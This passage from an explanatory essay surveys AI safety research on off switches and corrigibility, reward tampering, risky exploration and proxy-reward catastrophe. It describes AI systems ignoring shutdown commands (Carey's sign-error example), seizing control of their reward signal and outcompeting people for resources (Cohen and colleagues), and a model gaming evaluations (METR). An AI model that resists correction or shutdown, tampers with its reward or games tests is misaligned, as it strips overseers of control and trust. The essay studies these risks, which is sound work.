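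Making it harder to infer what people want doesn't fix the proposal. If the AI thinks that nothing it could observe would reveal the right goal, it has no reason to think that people's decisions are informative. Instead, it will average over the goals it can't tell apart and act as though that average were its fixed goal.

Defenders of uncertainty can answer that an AI no longer needs to defer once it has learned what people want. An AI that knew and shared a person's goal would refuse to be switched off only when switching it off would be a mistake by her own standard. This is a good answer if the AI learns the right goal. Even then, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that the AI should still listen to the human when she knows an important fact about the world that it may lack.

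People mainly want an off switch in case the AI has learned the wrong goal. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that is certain humans want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only which colour they prefer. It would eagerly ask people questions, but only about colour. If its information reward were calculated from its own beliefs, it would earn reward for every answer, and the reward would never lead it to question its assumption about paperclips.

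### Mistakes outside the AI's doubt

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a small example of such a mistake. An AI can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. The human knows the value of $\theta$, while the AI initially considers the two values equally likely.

There is also a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the AI calculates the value as $2 + 52\theta$. By that formula the risky action is worth 2 or 54, better than the safe one either way. The AI is properly uncertain about $\theta$ and willing to learn it from the human, but learning $\theta$ can't correct the sign. It takes the risky action whatever she recommends. If she later gets a chance to tell it to shut down, it ignores that instruction too.

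The error causes harm when $\theta$ is 1 and the sign is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. This contributes 5% of −50, or −2.5, to the expected result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so no human strategy can make the game worth playing.

Carey then tries several repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Program the AI to obey every shutdown command | The human can earn 0.9 on average, because she can stop a faulty AI before it does harm |
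| The same, but the AI can take a route on which nobody can give the command | The faulty AI takes that route |
| Pay the AI a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when it is working properly, so it achieves nothing |
| Pay it as much for shutting down as it expects from carrying on | It accepts shutdown if the route around the switch costs it slightly, and avoids shutdown if that route benefits it slightly |

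The theorems about deference don't apply to this AI, because they require the AI to have the right belief about $\theta$ and the right formula for turning $\theta$ into reward. Carey argues that designers should prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on only one small, carefully checked piece of code. In his example, a fixed command does better than learning, although it will fail if the AI can find a way around it.

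*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug when an AI ignores a shutdown command from someone likely to be mistaken. It looks like a feature in the car with the toddler but a bug in the AI with the sign error. Designers can't use the systems' explanations to distinguish the two cases, because both systems would claim to know better than the person at the switch.

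*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that the trouble comes from using a single reward. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and earlier researchers had set out five conditions for this. The paper considers a class of problems in which the agent can be shut down, or can permanently replace its reward with a much larger one. It proves that an agent maximising any single reward function will violate at least one of the five conditions in some problem in this class. The paper proposes several separate rewards in strict order of priority, with the safety rewards above the task reward. If the information reward also ranked below the safety rewards, no amount of information would justify disabling an off switch. The designers would still have to specify the safety rewards correctly.

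### Staying steerable while confident

A confident assistant can still respond to correction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe assistance games in which a person can redirect a robot with a single move, even if the robot was almost certain at the start that she wanted something else.

In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and only the person knows which. The person and robot have already stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot initially assigns A a probability of 0.2, and the person then places a block at the side.

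An ordinary robot assumes that she is working as she would if she were alone. A side block is her only sensible move for A, but one of two equally good moves for B, so the evidence favours A by two to one. With a starting probability of $b$, the new probability is at most

$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

which is 0.33 here. The robot still thinks B is more likely and puts its own block on top, which completes B. If she had placed her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted B. Whenever the robot starts with a probability below 1/3 for A, she has no move that gets her shape A. Assuming that she is more careful or more rational doesn't raise this ceiling.

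A "pragmatic" robot assumes that the person chooses her move to tell it something, so it can work out a code in which a side block means A and a top block means B. Each shape needs at least one move that fits the code, so she can send the message without an extra move. In the ideal case, one move raises the robot's probability for A from 0.2, or even from 0.01, to 1. On average, her first move gives the pragmatic robot 0.722 bits of information and the ordinary one only 0.171 bits.

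Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint plan if every goal has its own free signal and both players reason almost perfectly. Their algorithm checks whether a game meets the signal condition. The proof is a useful reply to the claim that a confident assistant must be impossible to steer. But it doesn't answer Carey's objection, because their game has no off switch and the robot always considers the person's real goal among the possibilities.

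It also matters whether she knows the code. Suppose she doesn't and works as she would alone, so that when she wants B, she places the side block half the time. The ordinary robot always completes B, which is wrong in 20% of cases. The pragmatic robot mistakes half of the people who want B for people who want A, so it is wrong in 40% of cases. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work questioned pragmatic robots for relying on how people behave, and respond that such robots give people more control whether or not the model of their behaviour is accurate. In this example, the pragmatic robot does give more control to someone who knows the code, but it serves someone who doesn't know it worse than the ordinary robot would.

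*The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the separate problem of when to apply human oversight if there isn't enough to cover every decision. People have to solve that problem too, because a switch is little use if nobody is watching.

### Taking control of the reward

A more capable AI system has more ways to get its reward without doing its intended task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how a system might alter the program that calculates its reward, or influence the human feedback used to train that program. As a real case of direct tampering, it cites experiments from the 1950s in which an electrode stimulated the pleasure centre of a rat's brain. The paper argues that nothing in principle prevents an advanced system from finding these methods, since people can easily see how they would increase reward.

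Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, go further and argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would be motivated to use them. Their agent has to learn its goal from the rewards it receives. Suppose our cook's user presses a button whenever she has enjoyed dinner, and each press sends the cook a reward of 1. The cook's goal may be to make dinners she enjoys, or it may be to receive the reward signal itself. As long as only good dinners lead to presses, both explanations fit everything the cook has seen.

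The cook can distinguish between the two explanations by burning the dinner and sending the signal itself. The reward then arrives, as the second explanation predicted. Any other test would also fit the second explanation, because any reward the cook observes is by definition what the signal delivered.

The test can look worthwhile even to a cook that considers the second explanation unlikely. Suppose it has 1,000 dinners ahead, gives that explanation a 10% probability, and expects an honest dinner to earn 0.8 on average. It expects to earn 800 if it always cooks honestly, but 819 if it sacrifices one dinner to the test and then follows whichever explanation passes. A cook that acts on a standard value-of-information calculation would therefore experiment on the reward system.

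The argument depends on several premises, and critics can question each of them:

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| The agent works out what might be causing its reward at least as well as a person would | An agent can understand the cause of its reward without wanting the reward, as a video-game player may know how to cheat and still want to win fairly |
| The agent is unsure what its goal is and treats reward as evidence about it | Training may leave the agent with a settled goal, so that it goes on learning about the means but not about the end |
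| The agent takes seriously the idea that the signal itself is the goal | Designers might build in a strong bias against that idea, if they knew how |
| A test is cheap and the agent will see that it is worth the cost | A test may be very expensive if people would notice it and shut the agent down |
| The agent has the means to take control of the signal and keep it | Present systems may lack those means, and nobody knows when later ones will have them |

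The objection about the video-game player is the most serious because it is about whether trained systems pursue reward at all. The hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea put a version of it to Cohen in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A defender can answer that an agent's deeper motive doesn't matter if the agent deliberately pursues reward for some reason. But this answer works only for systems that pursue reward even when it is obtained by cheating, which the player doesn't do. Whether training produces such systems is again a question of goal misgeneralisation, and an argument about ideal agents can't settle it.

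If the premises hold, an agent that controls its reward still has to make sure that nobody takes that control away. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food. Cohen says this result depends on assumptions, and asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid them.

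Some information rewards are easier to game than others. Ring and Orseau's ideal knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from observations it wrote itself, so it gains nothing by controlling them. But when a separate program calculates the number of bits and sends the result to the system, the system could treat that number as its goal, just as the cook could treat the button press.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and explain their concerns about each. Agents could be made to care only about the near future, to imitate people, or to avoid risk. An agent could also choose at random among the better actions of an ordinary policy instead of taking the best one. They also consider inverse reinforcement learning.

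### Exploring too thoroughly

An agent that has to learn about the world by experimenting can also do harm it never intended. Suppose each new kind of experiment has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. An agent that tries 100 of them will avoid disaster about 90% of the time. One that tries 1,000 will avoid it about 37% of the time, and one that tries 5,000 less than 1% of the time. A more capable agent can estimate the risks better, but it can also think of more experiments to try.

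Cohen, Hutter and Elliot Catt proved a general result of this kind. Roughly, if an agent is certain to end up acting optimally in every computable environment, and the real environment meets a further assumption, the agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. This is because it has to keep trying actions that might be traps to be sure of finding the best one in every environment. They propose an agent that explores by handing control to a mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. This agent is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance.

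The theorem covers only harm to the agent. Extending it to people is an extrapolation, but a natural one, since an experiment that can permanently disable a powerful machine may also injure people nearby. An information reward gives the agent more reason to run such experiments. Using a mentor reduces the danger by giving up the guarantee that the agent will find the best possible action. An agent whose sole objective is information would have no reason to accept that tradeoff.

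### When competence is the danger

An agent can learn a great deal about people's preferences and still know too little to be trusted with unlimited power. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much it would need to know about those preferences. They assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy $\hat r$ for the designer's true reward $r^*$. They also assume that both rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

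They compare this agent with two ignorant ones. An agent that acts at random, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, does little good or harm. An agent that expertly pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. A result is catastrophic, in their definition, if its value falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between the results of these two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

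$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, v\big)$$

Here $v$ is slightly more than the average value of expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal, and the divergence is between two coin flips with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $v$ of landing heads. The number $p$ measures how easily the agent can bring about a particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome that is easiest on average.

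If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $v$ is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The multiplier is large because knowing one good outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it. Nobody knows beforehand which good outcomes will be possible, so the designer has to supply a long list of them.

The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. People's preferences aren't like that, since someone who dislikes one burnt dinner will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with identical values, but they still assume that one group reveals nothing about another. They argue, but do not prove, that realistic generalisation is unlikely to overcome the problem.

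Under the same conditions, a weaker agent can be safe and useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that optimising even a proxy with very little information can improve on random behaviour, if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to that behaviour. Developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop training early. But these limits also reduce how much good the system can do.

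Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system might do better if it kept learning what the designer wants, including by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. This is a serious argument for information-seeking, because a system with a fixed proxy never learns what the proxy leaves out. They leave open when continual learning would prevent a catastrophe. The system would have to learn the relevant information before it took an irreversible action, and keep accepting corrections while it learned.

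### What current models do

Models far less capable than these ideal agents can game a test. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate of one model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

This result measures behaviour on tests, and evaluators estimating a system's capability now have to decide how to count its cheating. It doesn't show that the model wanted control of its reward in Cohen and colleagues' sense, and it doesn't concern an information reward. The experiments that did train language models on information rewards mostly used small models and simulated users. The claim that a far more capable model would find loopholes that the small ones missed is still an extrapolation.
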